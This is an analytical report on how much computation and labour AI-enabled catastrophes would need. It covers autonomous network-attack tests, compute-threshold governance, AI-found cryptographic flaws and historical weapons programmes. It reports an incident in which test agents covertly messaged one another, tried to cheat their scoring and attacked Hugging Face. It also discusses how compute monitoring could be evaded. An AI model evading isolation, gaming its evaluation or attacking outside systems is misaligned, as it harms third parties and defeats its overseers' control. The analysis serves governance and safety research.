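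Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. A setup mistake also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though still without passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no real users. AISI nevertheless regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

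The published accounts don't estimate how long people would need for Zero Energy, so it is uncertain how much human work a run replaced. Some news reports compare the five hours of the fastest run with the five months it took to build the network, but Thesis9 points out that building a network and attacking it are different jobs. The Last Ones is a better guide. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder, so a single run probably did more than 20 hours of expert work.

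The models also went beyond known methods by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behaviour AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to give both models its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI uses this rating for, among others, models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

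A model that succeeds on one network may fail on others. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

The mistake in the setup makes the test more relevant to Hubinger's argument, because the models started with some of the access that a trusted AI would have. The test is weaker evidence about a criminal group that starts outside the network. Such a group would also need a model without safeguards. OpenAI offers a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users and monitors their use of it, so others would have to steal the model, get around its safeguards or wait for a downloadable model to become as capable.

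Speed and numbers might matter more against real defenders. A security team could notice an intruder and shut it out during a 15-hour attack, so a faster model would have an advantage. A break-in at one company is also far from a catastrophe, and a plan that involved a thousand networks might need a thousand runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, those runs would total $168,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

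## The view that total computing demand keeps danger visible

A small model is easy to hide, but the computers that run it may not be. Some hope that governments and companies could spot a dangerous project by the total computation it uses, whatever the size of its model.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A catastrophe needs a large amount of AI labour or a large amount of search.
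2. Labour and search both use computation in proportion to their amount.
3. Large amounts of computation need chips, electricity and money, which leave records.
4. Governments or companies can therefore find a dangerous project even if its model is small.

Critics dispute different parts of this view. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a catastrophe needs much AI labour, because they think one instance could be capable enough. People who worry about a group that lacks only one expert reject the same premise. Byrnes can accept that more work takes more computation, but expects a new algorithm to need so little that one gaming chip would be enough. In Hubinger's sabotage scenarios, all three premises could be true and the conclusion would still be false, because the victims run the AIs on their own chips and the recorded use looks like ordinary business. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence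 Research Institute doubts that states can keep track of the relevant computers as AI comes to need fewer of them.

The premise that computation grows in proportion to the work is hard to deny at any one moment, because it is nearly a matter of arithmetic. But the ratio changes as models and chips improve, so a project that would be conspicuous this year might not be in five years.

### What a thief would still have to pay

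Someone who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of longer training for free, but has to pay for any ability that comes from longer reasoning each time the model answers. In an essay for Forethought, Ord imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the computation per task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold a year. A thief who wanted to use the model as widely as companies use today's leading models would spend far more running it than its developer spent training it. Openly released weights would lose value for the same reason.

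*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version of the essay, is more cautious. It says that weights would become "somewhat" less important, and it makes an exception for people who need very good answers to only a few questions, such as someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. They could have a model reason at length about each question, so more models would be good enough for them.

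*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about open models. Longer reasoning narrows the gap between open and proprietary models, so malicious users might choose an open one to avoid a company's safeguards. The two conclusions apply to different users, since a criminal with ten questions gains from an open model that reasons for longer, while an organisation that wants a million AI workers faces a large bill whichever model it uses.

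An organisation that needs a lot of computing power may also have to rent it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that heavy use could push people onto cloud services, where governments could require providers to check their customers' identities, as banks do. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains why such checks are harder for running models than for training them. Few customers train models, and those who do book long jobs, whereas a provider that runs models receives huge numbers of small requests, many from software.

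Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the running of models, and found that the technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. The ratings cover only the large commercial providers, so they mostly don't apply to someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

Ord's work also weakens the case for visibility. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but a developer can run a model across many sites. Ord expects this to make data-centre monitoring, customer checks and export controls less effective. A large project might therefore be expensive but hard to find, unless someone added up its purchases across all the sites.

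### Falling costs help the leaders too

Cheaper AI lets more people do what only a few could do before, but it also lets the richest developers do more. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect means that training a model to a given level of performance costs less over time, and the performance effect means that a given budget buys more performance. Both come from better chips and algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

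Suppose that a dangerous ability, X, costs $100 million to train at first, and that this cost falls tenfold every year. A large company spends $100 million on each model, a small company $1 million and a hobbyist $10,000.

| Year | Cost of training a model with X | Who can afford it | What the large company's $100 million would have cost in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | large company | $100 million |
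| 2 | $1 million | large and small companies | $10 billion |
| 4 | $10,000 | all three | $1 trillion |

The hobbyist gets X after four years because of the access effect. By then, the performance effect has given the large company a model that would once have cost $1 trillion. The example assumes that budgets stay the same and that everyone benefits equally from better methods. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others, and they may keep some of their methods secret.

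A large company will usually discover a dangerous ability first. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others can reproduce it a "critical period", in which developers can warn governments and prepare defences. A company might use its best model to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Even if its model were no better than theirs, it could run more copies or faster ones.

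This supports a weaker claim than the argument for visibility. A government that watches the largest clusters may learn which dangers are coming, but it won't necessarily see a hobbyist reproduce one of them four years later. The critical period is useful only if there is a defence to prepare, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields may favour the attacker. For example, a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Using the leading models for defence is also risky if they are hard to control.

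Some dangerous abilities may never need a large cluster. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold because similar tools could help people develop biological weapons.

### Whether the lead lasts

A leader that keeps spending more does not necessarily stay far ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer whose spending grows every year with one who always spends $1,000. They measure each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The gap in loss after *t* years is

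gap = *A*(*s*^*t* × *C*)^(−*α*) − *A*((*sg*)^*t* × *C*)^(−*α*)

where *C* is the computation that both can afford at the start, *s* is the yearly improvement they share from better chips and algorithms, and *g* is the yearly growth in the leader's spending. *A* and *α* are constants estimated from earlier models. With the values Gundlach and colleagues use (*s* about 3.9, *g* about 3.6 and *α* = 0.155), the gap peaks after a little over three years and falls to less than half of its peak by the tenth. An older estimate of *α* puts the peak at about ten years.

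The gap closes faster for someone who only wants to run models. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year, after allowing for better methods. They are unsure whether their results hold for models that learn from their own attempts rather than from human text, and such models are now very important.

Two models with a small gap in loss might still differ greatly in what they can do. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that this depends on what people measure. The gap between the rich developer and the poor one eventually disappears if the measure has an upper limit, such as the share of test questions a model gets right. Without a limit, the gap usually lasts, and closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which is extremely slow. Chess programs show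 both patterns. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer adds nothing against people, but it may still help against another program.

Fogelson and colleagues apply this to dangerous abilities. Guiding a novice through the main steps of a dangerous process may be something a model can either do reliably or not. If so, limits on computation would only delay when models that need little computation could do it. More computation may keep increasing the number of targets an attacker can reach, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders. Total computation would then still matter for harms that depend on these abilities, which are also the harms for which an attacker would want many fast copies. The argument that computing demand keeps danger visible therefore applies much better to a mass attack than to a single piece of expert advice.

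### Rules that count only training

Existing rules are mostly based on the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses the same figure. Ansari notes that neither the European threshold nor the American order imposes any duties related to the computation used to run a model.

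Someone can therefore stay below the threshold and run the model harder. Ord's essay for Forethought gives a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

effective training computation = training computation + 0.7 × increase in computation per task

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 times as much computation per task, it gains 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 powers of ten and performs like a model trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, well above every threshold. Ord cautions that many methods stop helping long before that point. At least one real model below the thresholds has matched a leading one. According to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and equalled the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

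The gap in the rules doesn't refute the argument for visibility, because using more computation per answer also adds to total demand. Whether anyone would notice depends on how often someone does it. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Finnveden uses, Ord's model would have about 90 billion parameters. If an ordinary answer took 1,000 tokens, an answer with 10,000 times the computation would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 at full capacity could do that in half an hour, and nobody would notice. A million such answers a day would occupy more than 20,000 H100s.

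In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that training its models had also taken less computation than outsiders thought. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that a 10^26 threshold might miss some quite capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June.

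The news worried people who want international agreements on AI. One proposal, Plan A, would make research on better algorithms public, on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit it. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) suggested that unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous, or might be already. Another user replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models had probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. Even 10^26 FLOP would take about 26,000 H100s three months at half capacity, so a small group could not easily hide such a training run today.

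Ord would keep the thresholds on training computation, since the most capable models will probably still need a lot of it, and they also gain from longer reasoning. One option is to add a lower threshold for models specially trained in long reasoning. Another is to test what models can do when given a lot of computation for each task. A threshold that also counted the computation used to run a model would be harder to apply, because that amount would depend on what each user did with the model.

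### Barnett's argument

A dangerous model could also go unnoticed because the computation needed for one keeps falling. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, warns that nations may become unable to monitor all the relevant computers. The paper uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year.

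But better algorithms come from experiments, which also use computation. Barnett studied whether limits on computation would slow progress in algorithms. The study lists 36 innovations in the main stage of training that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used in the original experiments and the power of the hardware.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, though some of these needed many chips for a short test. For the others, the FLOP used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more on experiments as well as benefiting from cheaper chips. Yet a limit of eight H100s, or of the total computation used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone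 are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

The study counts only published experiments. It leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale, so the true requirements may have been higher. Researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully, though. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and limits at that level might slow progress more. But much of the past research that made AI more efficient was too small in scale for any government to have noticed.

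*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 10,000 chips today would then fit on eight of the same chips in about six and a half years at the slowest rate, or in less than two at the fastest. Barnett thinks that if the trend continued until one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible.

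Governments would lose control over running a dangerous model sooner than over training one. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of its weights has been deleted. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to prevent such training. To contain a dangerous model after training, they would have to monitor even small clusters.

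A few chips can run only a limited number of instances, however, so they are enough for a catastrophe only if causing one takes little AI labour. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model makes this more plausible, because it includes models that could substantially help people build more dangerous successors. Barnett also concedes that if a model needed a lot of computation at run time to become dangerous, perhaps only large clusters that governments already monitored could provide it. For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

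### The quantities that would decide the matter

The disagreement comes down to whether a project needs more chips than its owner could run unnoticed. The number it needs is

chips = (*W* × *F*) / (*T* × *H*)

where *W* is the number of tokens the AIs must process to do the work, *F* is the FLOP per token, *T* is the time available in seconds and *H* is the FLOP per second that each chip delivers in practice.

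*W* is the most uncertain quantity. It might be a few thousand tokens if the project lacks only one idea, or many trillions if it needs the work of a large organisation. Switching to a smaller model reduces *F* but may increase *W*, so how much total computing this saves depends on the task. The smaller model may be unable to do some tasks however long it runs.

A project can use fewer chips if it takes more time. Work that would take 12,000 chips one month could be done by 1,000 chips in a year, if the work can be divided that way and nothing else requires it to go faster. A project that had to act faster than defenders would not have this choice.

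The number of chips that could go unnoticed depends on who is looking and on who owns them. A thousand chips might stand out if a new company with no customers bought them, but not if a large cloud provider did. More chips could go unnoticed as they spread to more countries, or fewer if governments followed Barnett's advice to track them.

As models become more efficient, a fixed amount of work takes fewer chips. But an attack may come to require more work if defenders use the same models to find intruders and repair weaknesses. The attacker would then need more attempts, or faster ones, to achieve the same result. These defenses would not protect against a danger that requires only one good answer from a model.

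## Catastrophes limited by an idea and catastrophes limited by labour

Anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe has to find a plan that would work and then carry it out. In a design-type catastrophe, the hard part is finding the plan, because it depends on a discovery that few people or machines could make. In an execution-type catastrophe, the plan may be common knowledge, and the hard part is doing a large amount of work over a long time or in many places at once.

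The labels are descriptive, and other writers have made similar distinctions. Puri contrasts pathogen design with mass surveillance. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that in AI research, running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but does much less to make harder problems solvable. If the same is true of weapons and attacks, extra copies would help more with execution than with design.

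### What remains once the plan is free

One way to sort cases is to imagine being handed the finished plan, then ask how much work would remain and who or what would do it. A catastrophe is design-type if little work remains and execution-type if nearly all the work remains.

The test also helps with counting chips. The *W* in the formula for chips, the number of tokens the AIs must process, has two parts:

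*W* = tokens to find the plan + tokens to carry it out

If the plan is already available, the first part drops out. The second part covers only the work that AIs do themselves, and a factory or a hired driver may do a lot of work for the project without using any AI chips.

Finding the plan can also take a lot of labour. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, mentions the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI solved it in 2026 with a swarm of about 10,000 agents. But a project has to find an idea only once, and anyone who steals the result doesn't have to repeat the search.

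| Case | Work left once the plan is free | Who or what could do it |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical break in widely used cryptography | Running the calculation, then using what it unlocks | Ordinary computers, then people or AIs |
| A novel pathogen | Laboratory work before release, and little afterwards if it is contagious | Skilled staff and commercial suppliers |
| Simultaneous attacks on many networks | Separate work on each network, against its defenders | AI agents, criminals or self-spreading software |
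| Seizing and holding political control | Most of it, for as long as control lasts | Officials, soldiers and police, or AIs that replace them |

Events in 2026 provide evidence about cryptography and network attacks. The other two rows rest on general reasoning.

### A break in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent a message. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards agency, rest on different mathematics and aren't affected.

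The companies see no immediate threat to the public. When US agencies first announced the discoveries on 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). But in its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both assessments could be true if an attack were possible but expensive.

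Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms or disclose how many agents or how much computation the work took. They are also withholding their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries, and they have restricted access to the findings. The statement is good evidence that research with AI can produce a rare and dangerous idea, but without these details readers can't tell whether one instance could have found it, or how much work an attacker who learned the method would still have to do.

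Mathematical breaks differ greatly in how much work remains once someone has the idea. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two results from Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other is a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affects any system in use. Someone given a practical attack could run it immediately, but a method that only speeds up an impossibly long calculation might still leave it too long for anyone to finish.

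eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model completed the HAWK research in about 60 hours. That is quick for original research, although the elapsed time doesn't reveal how many instances were working.

The companies' response makes sense if the idea is what is scarce. They are protecting information and adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But secrecy may not last, since two companies found weaknesses independently and, as Anthropic and OpenAI point out, laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

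The discovery also creates a great deal of work for defenders, who have to replace the affected cryptography wherever they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to move their own systems to the new standards, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. An attacker could benefit from a single discovery long before defenders had finished replacing the cryptography.

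An attacker who broke a code would still have to use the break to kill people or gain lasting control of the world, for example by entering systems that people's lives depend on. A catastrophe that began with a mathematical idea might therefore require many separate attacks.

### Attacks on many networks

AI has already made ordinary cyberattacks cheaper. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, originally built to test defences. They combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that AI made attackers faster and more persistent, increased the scale of their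 work and cut their costs. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

These attackers already had a plan, since the weaknesses were known and the software was available, so AI contributed mainly labour. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had made a similar point three weeks earlier. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes him as saying that the danger arises because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses at scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The agency also expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much, according to its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026).

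The November finding describes what attackers were doing with the models they could get, but the best models can do more. A week later, the NCSC warned about those models in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, went beyond known methods in AISI's Zero Energy test. As such models spread, a network attack could depend on new ideas as well as labour.

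The number of copies matters most if the attacks have to happen at the same time. Suppose an attacker wanted to enter 1,000 networks and each took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time in the Zero Energy test. One instance attacking them in turn would need about 21 months, during which defenders could warn one another and repair the weakness. A thousand instances could finish within a day, but they would need far more chips at once.

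### How many agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents divided up an attack among themselves. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat. They then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to learn how the tests were scored.

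Early accounts assumed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The three, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give these figures:

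| Agents | Number |
|---|---|
| Started in the ExploitGym tests | tens of thousands |
| Used the shared message board | about 1,200 |
| Took part in the attack on Hugging Face | about 700 |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never meant to release. It doesn't include the number of agents involved, but the Washington Examiner reports that OpenAI called METR's figure accurate.

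The figure of 700 is approximate. The investigators had to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. Some of the 700 may also have joined in only briefly.

The figure also does not show how many agents the attack needed. One agent found the first way in, early on 11 July. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it on the message board, and hundreds then stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon, one of them gained much deeper access. A few agents made the important discoveries, although having hundreds searching made it more likely that one would succeed. Nobody has repeated the attack with ten agents to see how far they would get.

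Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Some agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the others. A lone agent couldn't run such an experiment and still be there to use the result. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

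But the agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts. By 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scoring system. The investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The attack faded after a large share of the agents, including every central coordinator that the investigators identified, stopped running by the morning of 12 July. The investigators couldn't establish why they stopped. The remaining agents also became less interested because the attack wasn't producing useful results, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. An attack that depends on continuing labour is vulnerable to anything that interrupts the workers, but a discovery would have stayed on the message board even if the agent that made it had been switched off.

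The incident also gives less reason to hope that heavy use of computing power would reveal an attack. OpenAI had started these agents and was paying for their chips, so it expected their computing use as part of a planned test. Hubinger's sabotage scenarios also involve computing use that the company running the AI expects.

### Pathogens and political control

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an overview from Forethought, lists bioweapons and drone swarms among the new destructive technologies that AI might bring. It treats a takeover by the people who control a superintelligence as a separate danger.

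A group that received a finished design for a pathogen would still need a laboratory and people able to work in one to produce it. If the disease spread from person to person, however, the harm could grow without further work by the group. The number of deaths would then depend little on the amount of labour, and the case would be closer to design-type. A weapon that doesn't spread by itself is closer to execution-type, because the attacker has to produce and deliver more of it to do more harm.

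Finishing a plan before any physical work begins is also less realistic in biology than in mathematics. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof without experiments, which makes such problems well suited to repeated attempts by a model. A biological design remains partly a guess until someone tests it.

Political control depends mostly on labour. A group might seize power quickly if it had supporters in a few important posts, but to keep power it would have to continually run the administration, collect taxes and deal with opponents. The opponents would respond to whatever the group did, so even an excellent plan would soon need revising.

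Rulers have always needed other people for this work, and those people can refuse to do it. If AI did the work instead, the number of instances would depend on how many officials, soldiers and police it had to replace, and a large state employs millions. But if most of them kept obeying orders, the group would need AI only for the few posts where a refusal could stop the group.

### Getting others to do the work

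An AI with a good plan could leave much of the labour to people who didn't know what they were working on, or who didn't care as long as they were paid. Directing them would take little computation. Suppose an AI managed 200 people by text and wrote 5,000 tokens a day to each. That comes to a million tokens a day, or about 12 per second, which a single instance could write. Reading the replies and planning would add to this, but the project would still need very few chips. The greater difficulty is that any of the 200 might become suspicious and report the project.

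Existing companies can do some of the work too, since they make equipment, ship goods and rent out computers for customers. The attackers in the NCSC's November report used software and models that others had built, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran some of their work on a cloud machine rented by someone else. But buying from a company leaves records, and the company may refuse to sell.

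Software that copies itself between computers could reach many networks without needing an AI instance for each one. It is less useful against people who fight back, because ordinary software follows fixed instructions, and defenders can block it once they understand those instructions. Software that carried its own AI model might adapt, but it could run only on computers with enough memory and processing power for the model.

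All these methods save labour but make the plan harder to get right. A scheme that depends on deceived workers has to survive their questions and mistakes, and self-spreading software has to work on computers its author has never seen. With a more capable AI, a task that once needed a large organisation could therefore come to need mainly a clever design. Labour can also make up for a lack of new ideas, as it did for the attackers the NCSC described, who tried old ideas faster and more often.

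### Physical work and hands-on skill

A sceptic could object that almost every catastrophe is ultimately limited by labour. People who receive a design still have to build it. They need materials, equipment and skills learned through practice, which experts often can't fully put into words. They also have to repeat the steps that go wrong. Some past weapons programmes employed thousands of people.

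Figures from AI research give this objection some support. Naam reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose by a factor of 124, while the number of experiments per researcher rose by a factor of only 1.6. Those experiments run on computers, and work with physical materials would probably be even harder to speed up. But the comparison leaves out the quality of the experiments, and choosing them better could reduce the number a project needs.

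The objection is convincing as a claim about total labour, but most of that labour is human, so the objection gives little reason to think that a catastrophe needs many copies of an AI. If 50 people in a laboratory each consulted a model all day, they would need at most 50 instances at a time. The few chips needed to hold a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro could easily serve them all. Investigators would be more likely to notice the staff, the building or the equipment orders than the chips.

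AI might also reduce the number of skilled people a project needs, by coaching beginners or by finding a design that avoids the most difficult steps. This argument is less certain, because a beginner may not notice a mistake, or may describe it so badly that the model gives the wrong advice. Coaching could still help a group a good deal if it has some trained people but lacks knowledge of one particular step.

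The objection hardly applies to a practical break in cryptography, which an attacker could use on ordinary computers. It is strongest against an AI acting alone, which has no staff or laboratory and would have to hire or deceive people, or use robots. If robots did most of the work, the AI would need factories to build them and enough instances to control them, which might mean a large population.

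## How many people past weapons programmes employed

Past weapons programmes are the most direct evidence of how much labour it takes to make a weapon that could kill many people. If AIs had to replace everyone in such a programme, its headcount would roughly indicate how many instances were needed. The largest programme described here employed more than 100,000 people at once. That seems to support the view that a catastrophe would need many AI instances, although most of those people built or ran factories, and much smaller groups have also killed people.

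### The headcounts

The Manhattan Project was the United States programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to show that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. In late 1942 it had been little more than a theory.

Many more people worked on the Manhattan Project over its lifetime than at any one time. It made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them came before the war ended in August 1945. At Hanford, one of the two main production sites, a fifth of the construction workforce left in an average month. AI instances don't resign or fall ill, so the number of posts is a better guide than the number of hires to how many instances a project would need.

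Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, was small by comparison. Wellerstein estimates from a chart that it and some related sites together had a couple of thousand staff at most. The Manhattan District, the army organisation in charge, covered Los Alamos in a separate volume from its official personnel history.

Estimates for the Soviet biological weapons programme vary more, partly because much of it was hidden in civilian institutes. Biopreparat, founded in 1973, was a network of such institutes and of factories, many of which also made ordinary medicines. Kenneth Alibek, its former deputy head, defected in 1992 and recalled in 1998 testimony, published by the Federation of American Scientists, that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees there. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* also relies on Alibek but puts Biopreparat's staff at about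 40,000, of whom 9,000 were scientists and engineers, and the whole Soviet programme's at about 70,000.

Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* puts the whole programme at about 65,000 people, including roughly 30,000 Biopreparat staff. The higher figure for Biopreparat may therefore include people who did only civilian work. Few of the staff were specialists in dangerous diseases. Another account from the Federation of American Scientists puts the number of these specialists at 1,000 to 2,000 and describes Biopreparat's staff as split about evenly between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes.

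Iraq's biological programme was much smaller. Smithson estimates that about 500 people worked on it, based on a United Nations report (2006) and interviews with inspectors. In that report, the United Nations counted more than 2,000 managers, scientists, engineers and technicians in Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes combined.

South Africa's apartheid government ran its chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, through companies that posed as private. Gould and Folb (2000) report in *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* that the chemical company, Delta G Scientific, had 120 employees. The biological company, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, had about 43 technical professionals, not counting assistants, cleaners and maintenance workers.

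The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had no state backing, carried out a nerve-agent attack in Tokyo in 1995. It also tried to develop biological weapons, but Zanders (2000), in *The Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, describes that effort as unsuccessful.

| Programme | Total staff | Scientific and technical staff | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at peak | – | 1942–46 | First atomic bombs, two of them used on Japan |
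| Los Alamos and related sites, within the Manhattan Project | a couple of thousand at most | – | from 1943 | Designed the bombs |
| Biopreparat | 30,000–40,000 | about 9,000 | from 1973 to the early 1990s | Took part in a programme that made biological agents in bulk |
| Project Coast | 120 at Delta G; Roodeplaat's total unknown | about 43 at Roodeplaat | 1981–93 | Large amounts of tear gas; poisons for killing individuals |
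| Iraq's biological programme | – | about 500 | 1983–91 | Filled bombs and warheads that would probably have worked badly; used none |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological work | small | – | until 1995 | No successful weapon |

None of these programmes killed millions of people. The two atomic bombs came closest, probably killing between 100,000 and 200,000. The table shows how many people worked on making weapons, and a catastrophe might take more work or a more effective weapon.

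The table also gives little reason to think that programmes with more staff do more harm. Iraq had perhaps ten times as many technical staff working on biological weapons as Roodeplaat, but never used what they made. South African units murdered opponents with poisons, and witnesses linked Roodeplaat to the supply of those poisons. Aum's biological work failed, but its nerve-agent attack killed more than a dozen people. Small programmes have killed individuals or small groups, which is much easier than causing mass death.

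### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about how many countries might follow the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France in building nuclear weapons. They called this the "Nth country problem". In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, set out to learn how far a country could get without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has released the surviving files.

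Livermore asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosion, meaning that having a few such weapons would give a small country more influence abroad. They could use anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified help, including computer calculations. They had security clearances because US law would treat any weapon design they produced as secret, but they were expected to avoid classified information.

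The laboratory also tried to stop its experts from giving hints. The physicists could communicate with the committee monitoring their work only in writing, so that no one's expression could tell them they were on the right track. Some hints may still have reached them. Their report has a section on possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in published work, but government reviewers have removed its details.

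The experiment was supposed to last a year but took nearly three. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for another job at Livermore in 1966. The team had a first full design by the end of 1965 and a final draft of its report in December 1966. A "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing government agencies and laboratories, presenting their results in the style of a television news programme.

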